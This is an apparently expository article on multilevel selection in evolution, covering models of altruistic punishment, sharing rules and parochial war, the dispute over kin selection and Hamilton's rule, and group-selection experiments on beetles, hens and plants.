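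Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson tested this reasoning with simulations in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003). They started with 128 groups, one of punishers and the rest of defectors. Individuals tended to copy others who earned more, and 1 per cent of the time they compared themselves with somebody from another group. In each period, a group had a 1.5 per cent chance of conflict with another. The group with fewer defectors was more likely to win, and the winner replaced the loser with a copy of itself.

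Cooperation remained common only in small groups unless there was punishment, which allowed it to survive in substantially larger ones. Cooperation also increased with the harm done to defectors and the frequency of conflict, and decreased with the loss punishers incurred by punishing. When this loss was fixed, punishers had difficulty surviving in large groups, as one would expect if punishment is advantageous because the loss becomes small.

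*Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* combines group conflict with a second proposed solution, in which individuals can choose not to take part in the joint project. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue that modest punishment can sustain a lot of cooperation without any selection between groups. But conflict does seem to encourage punishment in the laboratory. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* reports that people spent more on punishing defectors when their group was competing with another.

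### Contests between pairs of groups

Cooney turned the model by Boyd and colleagues into an equation, mostly for groups that contain only defectors and punishers. Each group enters contests at a rate Λ against opponents drawn at random. If W(z) is the probability that a group with a fraction z of punishers wins its next contest, the density f of such groups changes according to

∂f/∂t = ∂/∂z [z(1 − z)π(z) f] + λ f (2W(z) − 1).

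Here π(z) is the defector's payoff minus the punisher's, and λ is Λ/w_I, the rate of contests relative to the effect of payoffs on individual births. The first term describes selection within groups, as before. The second is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, because a win adds a group of this kind and a loss removes one.

If groups instead multiply at a rate set by their own payoff, the second term is λf(G(z) − Ḡ). A group that earns 2 then outgrows a group that earns 1 by the same margin, whatever the other groups earn. In contests, the margin can depend on the opponents. If the group with the higher payoff always won, both groups would multiply equally fast against opponents that earn 0, since both would win every time.

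Cooney compares several rules for who wins. Under one of them, a group's probability of winning is one half plus half its payoff advantage, with this advantage measured as a share of D, the largest possible payoff difference between two groups. The equation then takes the same form as the earlier one, so Cooney and Mori's theorem gives an exact threshold:

λ* = θD(c + q − p)/(b − c − q).

The expression c + q − p is a defector's advantage among punishers, and b − c − q is the average payoff of an all-punisher group. If groups multiply according to their own payoff, the threshold is the same but without D. The table uses b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 2, with p = 0.5 wherever there is punishment.

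| | Contests: threshold λ* | Contests: average payoff at λ = 4 | Own payoff: threshold λ* | Own payoff: average payoff at λ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No punishment | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Punishing costs 0.1 per defector met | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Punishing costs 4 per defector met | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Punishing has a fixed cost of 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.33 | 0.63 | 1.6 |

(The two kinds of competition are not directly comparable, because only in the second does λ include the sensitivity of group births to payoffs.)

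Punishment lowers the threshold under both kinds of competition. If p exceeds c + q, selection within groups works as in a stag hunt, so any amount of competition between groups is enough if some groups start with enough punishers. The share they need is (c + q + k)/(p + k), which is 52 per cent for p = 2, k = 0.1 and no fixed cost. (Cooney gives this share as c/p, which leaves out k.)

For other contest rules, Alexiou and Cooney conjecture that the threshold is θπ(1) divided by the difference between the probability that an all-punisher group beats an all-defector group and the probability that it loses. Cooney's simulations agree well with this formula for three such rules. In the example with p = 0.5 and no fixed cost, the threshold is 1 if all-punisher groups always win and 5 if they win 60 per cent of the time.

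### How the cost of punishing matters

The cost of punishing each defector, k, has no effect on the threshold or the long-run average payoff if groups multiply according to their own payoff. Both depend on groups made up almost entirely of punishers, who have hardly anybody to punish. A fixed cost of punishment remains even in those groups, so it increases the temptation to defect and lowers the group's payoff.

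When contests depend on payoffs, k can matter because it affects payoffs in uncooperative groups. If c + p + k + q exceeds b, a few punishers among many defectors lower the group's payoff below what it would be if everybody defected. This increases D, the largest possible payoff difference. The payoff advantage of an all-punisher group over an all-defector group is then a smaller share of D, so the all-punisher group wins fewer contests between the two.

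A higher k can increase the share of punishers while lowering the average payoff. In one of Cooney's examples, with b = 2, c = 1, p = 0.5 and λ = θ = 2, raising k from 0.1 to 4 increases the share of punishers, but the formulas give an average payoff of 0.16 instead of 0.5 because mixed groups lose so much through punishment. The share of individuals who cooperate is therefore a poor measure of how well a population does when cooperation includes harming others.

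Harsher punishment can also backfire by raising the threshold. If b = 3, c = 1, θ = 2 and the fixed cost is 1.8, which uses up most of the benefit of cooperation, the threshold is 5.6 when punishment does not harm defectors. It rises to about 6.5 at p = 1 and falls to 4.8 at p = 2. Cooney found this pattern only under rules that compare payoffs with the highest or lowest any group could earn. It does not occur when groups multiply according to their own payoff, or when the share of cooperative members decides contests, as in the model by Boyd and colleagues. The importance of the pattern is hard to judge without knowing which rule describes real conflicts.

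These results all leave out ordinary cooperators, so they don't address the second-order problem. Cooney therefore also simulated groups with all three types, using b = 3, c = 1 and p = 0.5. When punishing each defector reduced a punisher's payoff by 0.1, most groups ended up consisting mainly of punishers. Ordinary cooperators did better than punishers within each group, but defectors replaced cooperators faster in groups with few punishers.

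With a fixed cost of 0.1 for being ready to punish, punishers prevailed when competition between groups was weaker (λ = 3) and ordinary cooperators prevailed when it was stronger (λ = 10). The two-strategy formulas suggest why. If θ is 1, the average payoff is 1.9 − 1.14/λ in populations of defectors and punishers, and 2 − 2/λ in populations of defectors and ordinary cooperators. The second is higher when λ exceeds 8.6. Strong competition between groups can sustain cooperation without punishment, and being ready to punish then lowers payoffs without any benefit.

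### Sharing rules

Groups can also protect cooperators by reducing differences in payoff between members. In *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, Bowles (2006) calls this reproductive levelling. Examples include food sharing beyond the family and monogamy, which limits how many more children a successful man can have than other men.

Suppose each member gives up a fraction t of its payoff and the group divides the total equally. The group's average payoff stays the same, but the defector's advantage shrinks from c to (1 − t)c. In the two-level replicator equation, the threshold becomes (1 − t)θc/(b − c). With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 2, sharing two-thirds of all payoffs lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.33.

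Bowles uses a different model, in which all land is occupied and a group can grow only by taking over another's territory. In each generation, a group faces a contest with probability h. A group that survives doubles in size and then splits, and a group that fails disappears. If v is the difference in survival probability between an all-altruist group and a group with no altruists, altruism spreads in large groups when

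F_ST/(1 − F_ST) > (1 − t)c/(2hv).

The left side is the ratio of genetic variance between groups to variance within them. The right side contains the altruist's cost after sharing and the effect of altruists on their group's expected size. The benefit b does not appear because the land is occupied, so the group cannot use the benefit to grow.

For his main estimates, Bowles uses F_ST = 0.076, the median for a set of recent hunter-gatherer populations, and assumes one contest every seven generations. The table shows the highest cost, as a fraction of normal reproductive success, at which altruism can spread when v is 0.5 and b is 0.05.

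| Share of payoffs pooled | 32 adults per group | Very large groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| One third | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| Two thirds | 0.053 | 0.035 |

Bowles considers two-thirds plausible, based on how foragers share food. A sacrifice of about 5 per cent of an individual's reproductive success could then evolve in groups of 32, compared with less than 2 per cent without sharing. (The smaller groups allow a higher cost partly because altruists there receive a noticeable share of the benefits themselves.)

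In his model, Bowles takes the sharing rule as given and assumes that following it is in each member's interest. This avoids the problem that defectors do better by keeping what they earn. In a commentary quoted in Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*, Boyd accepts that levelling could explain why altruism has been stable among humans but questions whether it is enough to explain how altruism began.

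### Helping insiders and fighting outsiders

Bowles treats the frequency of contests as an input to the model, whereas Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, let it evolve. Each individual in their model is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight, because parochial individuals who are not altruists will not risk their lives for the group.

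Both traits are costly inside a group. An altruist pays 0.01 towards a public good worth 0.02, which all 26 adults share equally. A parochial individual forgoes the gains from peaceful exchange with tolerant outsiders. Each generation, the simulation pairs up the groups:

1. The meeting is peaceful with a probability equal to the product of the two groups' tolerant fractions. Otherwise it is hostile.
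2. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' fractions of fighters, so evenly matched groups rarely go to war.
3. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If the group with more fighters wins, it also kills some of the surviving losers. A lead of 20 percentage points in fighters means that half of them die.
4. Offspring of the winners fill the empty places in both groups.

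A group cannot grow in any other way, so altruism that only makes its members richer does not help the group spread. The model has 20 groups, and a quarter of individuals migrate to a random group in every generation.

The population spends most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, only 4 per cent of individuals are parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. The population occasionally moves between them, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Neither altruism nor hostility can spread without the other, because altruists who never fight win no territory and hostility has no use in a group where nobody is willing to fight.

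Parochial altruists benefit from their group's victories, but not enough to offset the risk of dying. They persist because evenly matched groups avoid war, so most parochial altruists who do fight belong to the stronger side. The gains from victory therefore go mainly to groups that already have many parochial altruists. In the peaceful state, tolerant individuals have a similar advantage, because peaceful exchange takes place mostly between groups that both have many tolerant members.

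Choi and Bowles found that altruism and war could have evolved together if genes for such behaviour existed, but they do not claim that these genes exist. They also stress that teaching and experience can redirect or override human parochialism.

### Rules for managing a resource

Competition between groups can also spread rules, as in the simulations in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*. Individuals live on a grid and harvest a resource that grows back. Some take no more than the resource can sustain, while others take as much as they can. Individuals also differ in whom they attack, whom they share their resource with, and whether they monitor others and exclude those who take too much. They pass these traits to their offspring and sometimes copy a larger neighbour. A coloured marker identifies each individual's group.

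When each individual harvested only from its own patch and those of its neighbours, the population survived for all 1,000 steps in 98 per cent of runs. Many individuals first exhausted their surroundings and died. Those who showed restraint and kept others out then spread slowly into the empty land. During the first half of the simulation, selection between groups favoured restraint in 96 per cent of the periods measured, whereas selection within groups favoured it in only 12 per cent. Selection between groups also usually favoured shared access within the group, defence against outsiders and monitoring. These rules match principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in communities that had long managed common resources.

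When everybody harvested from one global stock, the population died out in every run, after 123 steps on average. A group that held back left more for all the others, so it gave up some of its harvest without gaining an advantage over them. Selection between groups then mostly opposed restraint as well. Competition between groups can protect a resource only if the groups that look after it keep the benefits.

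The percentages come from the Price equation, so, as in the cold tolerance example, they do not prove that the rules themselves made groups succeed. Comparing the simulations with local resources to those with global resources gives stronger evidence about the cause, because they differ only in who can use which resources.

### How much war and how little migration

Many biologists doubt that selection between groups could have produced human altruism, because migration makes groups too similar. Models of group conflict also seem to work only if wars are frequent and have clear winners. Modellers have answered these objections, though some answers are better than others.

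Choi and Bowles report that 3.6 per cent of the population dies in war per generation in their model's warlike state, less than a third of Bowles's estimate for early humans from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. How often contests are needed also depends on how strongly payoffs affect individuals. In Cooney's equation, if w_I is 0.1, λ = 1 requires only one contest per group every ten individual lifetimes. But the equation leaves out migration, which harms cooperation more when contests are rare.

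Some models assume very decisive contests. In *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, the group that contributes more is certain to win once the difference in average contributions exceeds 0.1. Bowles answers that destroying a whole group in his model represents the accumulated effect of many small raids and losses of territory. Altruists also need only a modest advantage in contests. At a cost of 0.02, with two-thirds of payoffs pooled, altruism can spread in large groups if all-altruist groups survive about 64 per cent of contests and groups without altruists survive 36 per cent.

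The results on migration are more mixed. In Choi and Bowles's simulations, a quarter of individuals migrated every generation, which is not a low rate, but more migration or larger groups reduced both war and parochial altruism. Bowles's F_ST values come from real populations, so they already include the effects of past migration. However, they mostly describe genes that are not under selection, and selection against altruists should eventually make groups more alike. In Bowles's simulations, differences between groups in the share of altruists first grew for tens of generations, which would give group splits and extinctions time to renew those differences.

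The cancellation effect is a more serious problem for Bowles's estimate, which relies on F_ST alone and is therefore too high if groups mainly fight their neighbours. Bowles points out that the higher values apply if most conflicts cross the boundaries between ethnic and language groups. Among groups of the !Kung people of southern Africa, F_ST is only 0.007. If groups this similar mainly fought each other, the highest cost at which altruism could spread in large groups that pool two-thirds of payoffs would fall from 0.035 to 0.003.

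## Is group selection different from kin selection?

Bowles's estimate of how much altruism war could support depends on F_ST, which also measures how closely related the members of a group are. One could therefore describe his model as a model of people helping their relatives. Biologists have argued since the 1960s about whether that is a rival explanation or the same one in other words.

### How biologists came to reject group selection

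Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a tribe whose members were ready to help each other would defeat other tribes, even though its bravest members often died young. David Sloan Wilson and the ant specialist E. O. Wilson trace multilevel selection back to this idea. But Smith writes in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020) that biologists before the 1960s were often unclear about whether selection acted on individuals or groups.

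In 1962 the ornithologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals breed less when their numbers threaten the food supply, and that groups without this restraint die out. The obvious objection is that an animal ignoring this restraint would leave more offspring than its neighbours.

John Maynard Smith modelled this objection in 1964. In his model, mice live in separate haystacks for several generations, then mix and found new colonies. Aggressive mice outbreed docile ones in haystacks that contain both, but haystacks with only docile mice produce more mice. Maynard Smith concluded that aggression almost always wins. He preferred W. D. Hamilton's theory of altruism towards relatives and coined the term "kin selection" to distinguish it from group selection.

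ProSocial World calls at least one of the model's assumptions "fatally biased". Maynard Smith assumed that aggressive mice take over every mixed haystack completely before the mice disperse. In the earlier example, where groups A and B start with 80 and 20 per cent cooperators, this assumption would leave no cooperators in either group. But one generation of selection lowers their share in group A only to 74 per cent.

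George C. Williams argued in 1966 that a trait can benefit a group without having evolved for that purpose. A herd of fast deer escapes predators well, but speed evolved because it benefits each deer. The same reasoning applies to the cold tolerance example.

Biologists rejected the claim that animals generally evolve to do what is good for their group, even when it harms them as individuals. Their objections do not rule out the weaker claim that some selection acts between groups and sometimes outweighs selection within them. David Sloan Wilson revived this weaker claim, later with the philosopher Elliott Sober. Gardner (2017) uses the term "group adaptation" only for cases where within-group selection is negligible. Cooperators increase overall across groups A and B, but this case does not qualify because the within-group term of −0.16 nearly cancels the between-group term of 0.18.

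### Hamilton's rule

In Hamilton (1964), *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, an individual's fitness is a sum. It consists of a basic unit that everybody has, the effect of the individual's own genes, and the effects of its neighbours' behaviour. Inclusive fitness leaves out the help an individual receives from others and adds the help it gives, multiplied by its relatedness to the recipients. A gene for helping spreads if it raises inclusive fitness, which gives Hamilton's rule:

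rb − c > 0.

Here c is the helper's loss of fitness, b is the recipient's gain, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the gene than a random member of the population. It is 1 for identical twins, one half for full siblings and 0 for strangers. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours helping a full sibling (rb = 1.5) but not a half-sibling (rb = 0.75).

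The rule also applies to groups A and B. The average cooperator lives in a group with 68 per cent cooperators, and the average defector in a group with 32 per cent. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness r between members of the same group. It equals the between-group share of the variance, V_B/V, so rb > c is the same condition as the one from the Price equation.

A cooperator's inclusive fitness is 1 − 1 + 0.36 × 3 = 1.08, and a defector's is 1. The difference is 0.08, the same as the difference in offspring, since the average cooperator has 2.04 and the average defector has 1.96.

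Gardner obtains b and c from a regression of an individual's fitness on its own type and its partner's. Contextual analysis uses the same kind of regression. Its total of 0.02 for groups A and B equals V(rb − c), or 0.25 × 0.08. The kin selection account and both group selection accounts therefore agree on whether cooperation spreads and how fast.

### The case for a single process

Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a distinct process when they published their model of splitting groups, and they invited others to derive their results from kin selection. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) did so in *Group selection and kin selection*.

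Their derivation follows the model's two stages. In the first, as cooperators spread within a group, only the cost to the individual affects the direction of selection, so selection opposes them. In the second, groups compete. By then, all members of a group descend from one ancestor, so relatedness is 1 and selection favours cooperation. Adding the effects of both stages gives Traulsen and Nowak's condition exactly. If relatedness of 1 were all that mattered, the benefit b would only have to exceed the cost c. The condition requires more because the number and size of the groups determine how much each stage counts.

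Lehmann and colleagues also analysed a model in which all adults die after breeding and every group splits in every generation. With m groups of n members, of whom a fraction μ migrate, relatedness is approximately

R = 1 − (n − 1)(1/m + 2μ).

With 100 groups (m) of 10 individuals (n) and one migrant in every thousand individuals (μ = 0.001), relatedness, R, is about 0.89. Hamilton's rule then requires a benefit-to-cost ratio above 1.12. The condition that Lehmann and colleagues derive, b/c > 1 + n/m + 2nμ, gives the same threshold.

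They conclude that both models describe kin selection, because offspring mostly stay in their parents' group, so group members are relatives. They think a separate name for the mechanism only causes confusion. Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner, and later James Marshall, have also defended the equivalence of group selection and kin selection.

Frank, whom Hamilton trained, goes further in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013) and argues that there logically cannot be a group selection controversy. Living in groups is one cause of genetic similarity between those who interact, but kin selection also covers populations without clear groups. Frank finds thinking in terms of groups intuitive but says that starting from them makes problems much harder to solve. This last argument is about convenience, and the models in earlier sections,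 which follow whole groups as they split or fight, suggest that it does not hold for every problem.

### What counts as kin

The equivalence also depends on what relatedness means. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (van Veelen, 2020) distinguishes kin selection, a process in which individuals resemble each other because they inherited a trait from a common ancestor, from Hamilton's rule, a formula that may or may not predict the direction of selection. If strangers with the same norms seek each other out, their resemblance does not come from common descent. Competition between groups formed this way would be group selection without kin selection, even if Hamilton's rule predicted the result correctly.

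A broader definition counts any resemblance above the population average as relatedness. Group members who resemble each other this much then count as kin, but the claim that altruism requires relatedness becomes much less informative. In the donation game, cooperators can increase only if relatedness, r, exceeds c/b, whatever causes the resemblance.

Kay, Keller and Lehmann surveyed 89 papers with models in which altruism evolved. According to *How does altruism evolve?* on Why Evolution Is True, they found that population structure had to create relatedness for altruism to evolve, even in models whose authors ignored or denied kin selection. This is a finding about the models if relatedness means common descent, but it follows largely from the definition if relatedness means any resemblance.

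In discussions of culture, van Veelen considers it legitimate to use "kin" only for genetic relatives or to include people who learned an idea from the same person. But he thinks inclusive fitness is irrelevant to many questions about human groups, such as how people learn and how uniform their groups are.

### The dispute over insect colonies

The most public argument about kin selection began with Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010), *The evolution of eusociality*. Eusocial animals live in colonies where most members raise the young of others instead of breeding. In ants, bees and wasps, males have one set of chromosomes and females have two, a system called haplodiploidy. As a result, full sisters have a relatedness of three quarters, while a mother and daughter have one half. Biologists once thought this explained why workers raise sisters and why eusociality evolved so often in these insects.

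Termites never fitted the haplodiploidy hypothesis, and biologists later found eusocial beetles, shrimps and mole rats without haplodiploidy. The statistical association between haplodiploidy and eusociality disappeared, and researchers abandoned the hypothesis. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson also argued that inclusive fitness theory itself requires restrictive assumptions and that ordinary models of natural selection can replace it. More than a hundred biologists signed a reply, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (2011), accusing the three of misunderstanding the theory and misrepresenting the evidence.

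The failure of the haplodiploidy hypothesis barely weakens Hamilton's rule. Full siblings in a termite colony have a relatedness of one half, so under the rule workers can still evolve if the benefit of helping is more than twice its cost. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson themselves note that biologists did not consider this failure fatal to the theory. They raise a more serious objection to the theory's assumption that the effects of behaviour are separate amounts that can be added up.

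### When the effects of helping do not add up

Suppose two partners can start a project that gives each of them 3, but only if both contribute, and each contributor loses 1 whether or not the project starts. Two contributors then gain 2 each, a lone contributor loses 1, and anyone who does not contribute gets 0. Suppose also that partners are of the same type with probability r = 0.2 and otherwise meet at random. If a fraction x of the population contributes, a contributor's partner also contributes with probability 0.2 + 0.8x. Contributors do better on average than non-contributors if this probability exceeds one third, which happens when x exceeds one sixth.

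The values of b and c in this game depend on what the partner does. If an individual switches from defecting to contributing while its partner defects, it loses 1 and helps nobody. If its partner already contributes, the individual gains 2 by switching and its partner gains 3.

Van Veelen, Veller and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton's rule*, compare this counterfactual way of measuring costs and benefits with the regression method, which fits the best straight-line relationship across the whole population. Hamilton's rule can fail with counterfactual costs and benefits but always gives the right direction with regression values. In the example, the regression gives:

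| Share of contributors, x | b | c | rb − c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.80 |

The last column equals a contributor's payoff advantage, so the rule is correct in every row. But b and c change with the share of contributors, even though the game stays the same. Calculating them requires knowing how everyone fares, which is already enough to tell which type is spreading. Van Veelen therefore describes regression costs and benefits as reverse-engineered to make the rule hold.

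The main distinction is between linear and non-linear games. Van Veelen (2009), in *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation*, found that inclusive fitness gives the right answer in linear public goods games but can give the wrong one in non-linear games. Relatedness can help cooperation even where Hamilton's rule gives the wrong answer. In the project game, for example, cooperation needs contributors to make up more than a third of the population if partners meet at random, but only more than a sixth at a relatedness of 0.2.

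Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes to resolve the dispute by giving different kinds of interaction different rules, with simpler rules as special cases of more complex ones. For the project, one can keep the cost at 1 and the joint benefit at 3 and use the condition

3 × (probability that a contributor's partner also contributes) > 1.

Population structure now affects only the probability, and the cost and benefit don't change with x. One of van Veelen's reviewers traces both options to the biologist David Queller, who in 1985 added terms for such joint effects and in 1992 redefined b and c by regression instead. The reviewer says most inclusive fitness theorists adopted the 1992 version. *In the Light of Evolution* (2011) returns to added terms and uses the name "kind selection" for cases, such as the project, where a behaviour affects others differently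 depending on whether they share the trait.

Van Veelen's version does not predict evolution either. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a 2025 commentary on the paper, points out that one must still specify the outcome of selection in advance. Van Veelen's terms do have the advantage of describing the interaction itself.

The outcome can also depend on how genes control behaviour, as in Bergstrom's example of older and younger siblings. *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations*, also from 2025, finds that this makes no difference in the donation game, where a population reaches full cooperation whenever Hamilton's rule holds. In other prisoner's dilemmas, it can determine whether full cooperation is stable.

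### A model said to be beyond inclusive fitness

In *A simple model of group selection* (2014), van Veelen, Luo and Simon make two objections to inclusive fitness that do not depend on a complicated game. They start from Luo's two-level model, which Cooney also extended. They argue that inclusive fitness gives correct predictions only if the definition of relatedness changes continuously with the model's parameters, and that it cannot describe how the population changes over time.

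The donation game shows how the problem with relatedness can arise. Let k be the between-group share of the variance. In the two-level replicator equation, the overall share of cooperators is rising at a given moment if

λ(b − c)k > c(1 − k).

The left side is their gain from competition between groups, and the right side is their loss within groups. At λ = 1 this becomes kb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with k as relatedness. At other values of λ, one can keep the form rb > c with the same b and c only by setting

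r = λk/(1 − k + λk).

For groups A and B, where k = 0.36, this gives:

| λ | Required r | rb | Share of cooperators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.66 | Falls |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.08 | Rises |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.59 | Rises |

The groups contain the same individuals in every row, so a measure of how closely related they are should not change.

In this version of the model, however, measuring the cost and benefit in fitness instead of payoff avoids the problem. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* states Hamilton's rule this way. The cost of cooperation is still c, but the benefit to other group members is c + λ(b − c), because it includes the faster reproduction of the whole group. Hamilton's rule with r = k then gives the right direction of selection at every λ. The objection to relatedness therefore depends on using payoffs as the costs and benefits.

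Relatedness can be harder to define in finite groups. *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* reports that this difficulty arises in a similar model even under weak selection, partly because individuals never change groups and one type can take over a group by chance.

The objection about time is harder to avoid. Two populations with b = 3, c = 1 and λ = 2 can both start with half cooperators and a relatedness of one third, but differ in how cooperators are distributed among groups. In one, every proportion of cooperators is equally common among the groups. In the other, half the groups have 79 per cent cooperators and half have 21 per cent.

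| Time | Cooperators if groups start evenly spread | Cooperators if groups start at 79% or 21% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 53% |
| 3 | 74% | 16% |
| Long run | 75% | 0% |

The populations start with the same costs, benefits, relatedness and rate of increase. Their outcomes differ because only the evenly spread population has groups close to full cooperation. Recalculating relatedness at every moment gives the right direction of change each time, but this requires the full distribution of groups, which comes from solving the two-level equation.

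The Price equation has the same limitation when applied to groups, as do the corrected versions of Hamilton's rule that Simon, Fletcher and Doebeli found. The example therefore shows only that a condition for the direction of change contains less information than a full model, not that kin selection and group selection are different processes.

Rubin (2018) argues in *The Debate over Inclusive Fitness as a Debate over Methodologies* that the problem lies in the statistical methods usually used with inclusive fitness. Rubin shows that one can also use inclusive fitness with the replicator equation, which does follow a population over time. This answers the objection if inclusive fitness means only a way of calculating fitness, but not if it means Hamilton's rule with a single number for relatedness.

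### The same predictions from different causes

Even when kin selection and group selection make the same quantitative prediction, one may describe the causes better than the other. The philosopher Samir Okasha has argued for judging them by causal structure as well as by their predictions. Birch and Okasha (2015) aimed to bring some detachment to the biologists' debate rather than to vindicate or debunk kin selection.

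The benefit in the two-level model, c + λ(b − c), illustrates the difference. If competition between groups stops, λ is 0 and the benefit falls to c, which is 1 in the running example. Hamilton's rule then requires relatedness above 1, which is impossible here. Cooperators still give their partners a payoff of 3, and relatedness has not changed, but cooperation declines because groups no longer compete. When siblings help each other survive in a population without groups, the benefit does not depend on such competition. Hamilton's rule can describe both cases, but it distinguishes them only if one asks where the benefit comes from.

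In *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), the philosopher Jonathan Birch likewise treats kin selection as a process in nature, whatever method biologists use to analyse it. It occurs when interactions between genetic relatives affect the direction of evolution. Birch has also proposed comparing populations by how closely related the interacting individuals are and how sharply the population divides into groups. Kin selection is the better description when relatedness is high and groups are indistinct, and group selection is better when groups are distinct and relatedness is low. No sharp line separates the two, and an insect colony can score high on both measures.

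David Sloan Wilson agrees with much of this. In a conversation with Birch in *Master Class*, he compares the theories to languages and says that he and Birch can both speak several. Bowles's foragers have a relatedness of 0.076 and contests in which whole groups lose their land, so they would be near the group selection end of Birch's scales.

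## Experiments on animals and microbes

Selection between groups can change a population only if groups differ and daughter groups inherit the differences. Experimenters can test this by choosing which groups produce the next generation of groups, much as a farmer chooses which animals to breed.

### Beetles selected by the population

Michael Wade measured selection at more than one level in the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*, in work published in 1976 and 1977. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (Marín, Clark and colleagues, 2026) lists his work as the earliest of 280 such studies.

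Each treatment had 48 populations, and every population started with 16 adults. Wade counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment, he founded as many new groups of 16 as he could from the largest population, then from the next largest, until he had 48 groups again. In another, he began with the smallest population and worked up. In the control treatment, each population founded one successor, so none could replace another.

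The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds, and Wade attributed the decline to selection within them. Flour beetles eat each other's eggs and pupae, which feeds the cannibal but reduces the population. The groups selected for size diverged from the controls within three or four rounds, at times by more than 200 per cent, and changes in cannibalism and fertility accounted for part of the difference. Inbreeding may also have shrunk the controls, but it can't explain why populations selected for large size did better, since they were founded by equally small groups.

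Selection between groups therefore outweighed selection within them, as the two-level models predict when λ is large. Here λ was very large. Filling 48 new groups took 768 beetles, so when populations had about 200 adults, the four largest could found the whole next generation.

### Hens selected by the cage

Hens in shared cages peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers usually limit the damage by trimming the hens' beaks. Breeding from the best layer in each cage may make the pecking worse, because a hen can lay well while injuring the others, which puts her in the position of a defector in the donation game.

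Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed hens with the same father in a shared cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole, instead of selecting individual hens.

| | Second generation | Sixth generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hens dying in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens that lived alone, whose annual mortality was 9.1 per cent. The hens laid more eggs mainly because they lived longer. Survival time doubled, while the rate of laying rose only from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hen-days.

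Muir's unselected hens lived one to a cage, so these figures don't compare selected and unselected hens under the same conditions. Craig and Muir (1996) made that comparison in a companion paper. They housed selected hens, unselected hens and a commercial strain, all with untrimmed beaks, twelve to a cage, with 48 cages for each stock. According to Marín and colleagues, the selected hens had better plumage and less cannibalism than either of the others.

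Muir's hen experiment shows that a cage's output can be heritable even when much of it depends on how the hens treat each other. The experiment doesn't separate group selection from kin selection, because each cage housed a single family. Muir also didn't breed a parallel line from the best individual hens in shared cages, which would have measured how much selecting whole cages added.

Farmers may have selected between groups of plants without meaning to. Wheat yields in north-western China rose over the past century while the plants' roots became smaller, less branched and deeper. Marín and colleagues cite research that attributes this partly to "unconscious group selection on root traits". A plant with spreading roots can take water and nutrients from its neighbours, but a farmer who keeps seed from the best field favours plants that compete less.

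### What a group passes on

Breeders can use a trait's heritability, roughly the share of its variation that offspring inherit, to predict how far the trait will respond to selection. The equivalent for groups is population heritability, which measures how much populations differ genetically. *Population differentiation and the correlation among traits at the population level* explains that the response to group selection is proportional to population heritability. It also found significant genetic variance between populations of two flour beetle species, both in population size and in how readily beetles emigrated.

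Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, tabulates twelve laboratory studies or sets of studies on group selection, in organisms from beetles to rats. All found a significant response, usually larger than classical models had suggested. Goodnight gives two reasons for the difference. In those models, members of successful groups were mixed before forming new ones, which destroys differences between groups in every generation, whereas most experimenters founded each new group from a single old one. The models also assumed that each gene has a fixed effect that adds to the effects of other genes, but many group traits depend on how individuals interact.

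In an experiment published in 1985, Goodnight directly compared selection between groups with selection within them. Goodnight grew the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* in populations of 16, with nine populations per treatment. Selection between groups kept the three populations with the largest or smallest average leaf area, and selection within groups kept the eight plants with the largest or smallest leaves in each population. Goodnight tested every combination of the two, with random choice as a control at each level.

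*Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that individual selection sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. Selecting plants for large leaves produced plants with smaller ones, and selecting beetles for a high emigration rate produced lines with a lower rate. In both cases the trait depended partly on interactions among individuals. A plant can have the largest leaves in its dish because it suppresses its neighbours, and its offspring would then suppress each other when grown together.

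A later experiment shows where such differences between groups can lie. Goodnight kept two species of flour beetle together and selected whole communities for the population size or emigration rate of one species. There were eight treatments, for high and low values of four traits, each repeated twice. The communities responded in all four traits. Goodnight then took them apart:

- With each species on its own, the differences between the selected lines disappeared.
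- With each species paired with an unselected strain of the other, the differences in emigration returned but those in population size did not.

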